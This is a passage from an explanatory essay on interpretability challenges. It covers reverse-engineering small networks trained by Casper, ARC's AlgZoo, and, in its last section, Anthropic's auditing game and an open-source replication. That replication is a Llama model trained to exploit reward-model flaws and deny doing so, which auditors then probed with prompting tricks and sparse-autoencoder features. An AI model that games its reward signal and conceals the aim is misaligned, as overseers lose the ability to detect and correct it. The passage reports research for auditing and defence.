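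To find out what the arms meant, they generated an image that strongly activated each neuron. Many of these images looked like a "1", and others looked like its negative, with light and dark reversed. The two kinds of neuron matched the two arms. They then added Casper's hint to the plot, and it was further along one arm than any other image. The image at the end of the other arm was an ordinary zero, which was uninformative, but the negative of the hint lined up perfectly with that arm.

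After some trial and error, they arrived at a formula. If *p* is the brightness of a pixel in the image and *c* the brightness of the same pixel in the hint, both from 0 to 1, then

similarity = sum over all pixels of *p* × (*c* − ½)

An image is in class 1 if its similarity is very high or very low, and in class 0 if it is in between. This rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images.

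Casper's actual rule used distance, the sum of |*p* − *c*| over all pixels. Images at a small or large distance from the hint were in class 1, and those at a medium distance were in class 0. The two rules are almost identical. If a pixel in the hint is completely black or white, *c* is 0 or 1, and |*p* − *c*| = *c* − 2*p*(*c* − ½). If every pixel in the hint were black or white, the distance would be a constant minus twice the similarity, so only grey pixels in the hint can make the rules differ.

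Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used interventions mainly to check this account, and one result led them to correct it. They expected that setting the neurons that detect the negative to zero would switch them off. Instead, this moved almost every image into class 1, because these neurons' normal contribution was below zero when they detected nothing. When the researchers used each neuron's lowest value instead, the results matched their predictions. Removing the 31 neurons that detect the negative reduced the network to chance on images that resemble the negative, while removing the 48 neurons that detect the "1" had little effect on its performance on those images. In causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

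The V and the two kinds of neuron were clues from inside the network. Someone working from a list of candidates would probably have started with rules about digits, such as odd versus even, and none of those would have been right. But the identity of the reference image came from the hint, so this is a weaker test of inspection. Casper regretted giving the hint, because another participant used it to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

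### A rule that the network had not learned

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112. Its labels came from a short program with a running total *z* that starts at 0:

1. Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
2. Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
3. Round *x*^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
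4. If *y* is less than 133 − *x* and *z* is less than −3, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if *z* is negative and 1 otherwise.

The network got 98.6% of all pairs right, but nobody recovered the program from it. In a second post with the same title, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that the network doesn't contain the program. They tried studying attention patterns, patching and removing neurons before they found any structure, and needed about 24 working hours to reach the main solution. Fixing the attention at its average left 92.9% of the network's answers unchanged, so they concentrated on this simpler version. They found that it uses two filters, each of which looks up one number for *x* and another for *y*, adds them, and compares the total with a threshold. It labels a pair 1 if the pair passes both filters.

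They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes of the two regions on the grid of *x* and *y* and filled in the gaps between the examples it had seen. Their hypothesis held up well in causal scrubbing, where the full network still got 94.1% of pairs right. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", because the challenge had been to find the program.

I would not count the missing program as a failure of inspection, because Casper used the program to produce the labels and did not build it into the weights. The challenge was based on the assumption that a network trained on a program's outputs would learn something like the program. If the two solvers were right, that assumption was wrong, and they found this out by looking at what the network did instead. Casper drew a similar lesson and warned against expecting every network to contain a neat algorithm like the one for modular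 addition.

A later post, *Thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, disputes the claim that there was no interesting algorithm. It treats each value of *x* as a row of the grid. Each row either has a single label throughout or switches label once or twice as *y* increases. The post describes groups of neurons that each push the output towards one label along part of a row. Adding the contributions of four neurons reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. The post also shows that attention matters more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought. Letting two of the eight heads work normally while the other six stayed fixed raised the match with the full network from 92.9% to 98.9%.

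This solution's author already knew Casper's program and drew the program's boundaries over the neurons' activations to interpret them. The author also suggests that the two accounts may be compatible, if the network has rules for the pattern of each row but only approximates the points where the label switches. Casper commented that the two projects had produced "fairly different pictures for the same process", and knowing the program did not settle which picture was better.

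*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), does not need a planted answer. The networks have fewer than 1,500 parameters, and ARC presents them as still unexplained. ARC judges an explanation by how accurately it estimates the network's loss for a given amount of computation, compared with running the network on a sample of inputs. As with compact proofs, an explanation can use any terms that make the estimate more accurate.

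### A language model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a blind trial in 2025, called an "auditing game", in which four teams of people investigated a much larger language model that it had trained to have a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, and concealed this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the game and their copy of the model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

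To make the copy, they trained Llama on invented documents describing about 50 supposed flaws in reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote, or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained the model to prefer answers that exploit most of these flaws, and finally to deny that it aimed to exploit them. The copy also exploited five flaws left out of the preference training, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the specific habits it was trained on.

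An auditor who sees only the model's answers could describe each habit correctly and still miss what connects them. Some clues in the original model came from prompts that avoided the usual question-and-answer format. Samples revealed something about the reward-model flaws 1.2% of the time when auditors had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% of the time when the prompt described the assistant in the third person. Both techniques essentially failed on the fully trained copy.

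Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the copy's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from them. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, quoted a country's population or added an unnecessary decimal place, and it was also active on the invented documents. These habits seem unrelated, so the shared feature suggests that they have a common cause. The researchers could find the feature without first proposing that cause.

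But the researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature. They ranked features by activity on the training prompts and examined the top 20. In the unmodified Llama, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and to text about AI. An auditor who relied on that label might easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a second game with the copy, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team discover the objective.
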